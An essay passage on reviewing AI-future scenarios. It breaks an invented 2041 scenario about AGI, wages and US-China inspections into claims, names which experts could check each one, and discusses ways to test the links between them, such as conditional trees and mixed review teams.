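*By 2041, five years after the first AGI, US output has tripled and wages have fallen from 60% of national income to 20%. Voters who lost their jobs have won every adult a fair share of the profits from AI. Now that nobody fears unemployment, the US and China let inspectors into each other's data centres, and both obey the rulings of an AI that neither can secretly control.*

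It contains at least nine claims.

| Claim | Who can check it | What they might ask |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives in 2036 | Forecasters, with machine-learning researchers | By which definition? |
| Output triples in five years | Economists | How much investment would that take? |
| Wages fall to 20% of income | Economists | Does total pay fall too? |
| Jobless voters win a share of the profits | Historians | How long did such changes take before? |
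| The share is fair | Philosophers | Fair to whom, and by what standard? |
| Inspectors enter the data centres | Security analysts | What could each side still hide? |
| Neither government can secretly control the AI | Machine-learning researchers | How could anyone test this? |
| Both governments obey an AI | Nobody | |
| The end of fear about jobs makes the countries trust each other | Nobody | |

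The economist can start with arithmetic. Tripling output in five years requires growth of almost 25% a year. If output was originally 100, total wages were 60. Output is now 300 and wages are 20% of that, which is also 60, so total pay hasn't fallen. If half the workers have lost their jobs, the others earn twice as much on average. These figures imply a country split between jobless people and very well-paid workers, though the writer may have imagined one united by falling wages.

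No discipline covers the last two claims. A security analyst knows why governments obey or ignore treaties, and a historian knows of rulers who accepted a foreign judge's decision, but neither has seen two rival powers obey a machine. The writer should label such claims as assumptions, because a reviewer's approval would add almost no support for them.

### Who checks the links?

The obvious objection to this method is that reviewers may pass every claim in a scenario that is false as a whole. Suppose they give each of the nine claims a 90% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all nine are true is about 39%. If nobody knows how the claims are related, the chance could be anywhere from 10% (if no two can be false together) to 90% (if one being false means all are false).

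Published scenarios have the same problem. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which drew on expert consultation, includes a "Take-Off" scenario in which the economy grows substantially, many people lose their jobs, and AI systems with the wrong goals pose severe risks. An economist might accept the growth and a machine-learning researcher might accept the risks, but neither might ask whether the economy could keep growing if those AI systems caused real damage.

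A writer can turn each stated link into an if-then claim and send it to specialists in the fields it connects. This will miss some conflicts, such as the one over wages in the invented scenario, because nine claims make 36 pairs and most of the links between them are unstated. Someone therefore also has to read the whole scenario for contradictions. That reader could be a careful generalist, since Ballantyne notes that spotting an inconsistency may not require expertise in the subject.

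Mixed teams can examine links in a scenario that no single specialist would. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop on four scenarios for 2030 with teams of technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warn against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative. Team members should write down their own views before discussing them, as participants in the persuasion tournament did.

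The Forecasting Research Institute has experimented with conditional trees, in which forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. A reviewer who gives the same probability in both cases sees no link between the two events. Nine yes-or-no claims would produce 512 possible paths, so this method is practical only for the few links the scenario depends on most.

Correcting one part of a scenario can also make it contradict another part. CFG, a European think tank, revised its AI scenarios through several rounds of feedback over a number of months. Reviewers who see only the first draft can't tell whether a later correction created a contradiction.

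None of these methods would produce evidence that less fear of unemployment makes rival countries trust each other. The writer could instead give the two governments another reason to accept inspections, such as each fearing a secret AI project in the other country more than it fears the inspectors. A security analyst could then check that reason against the history of arms control.
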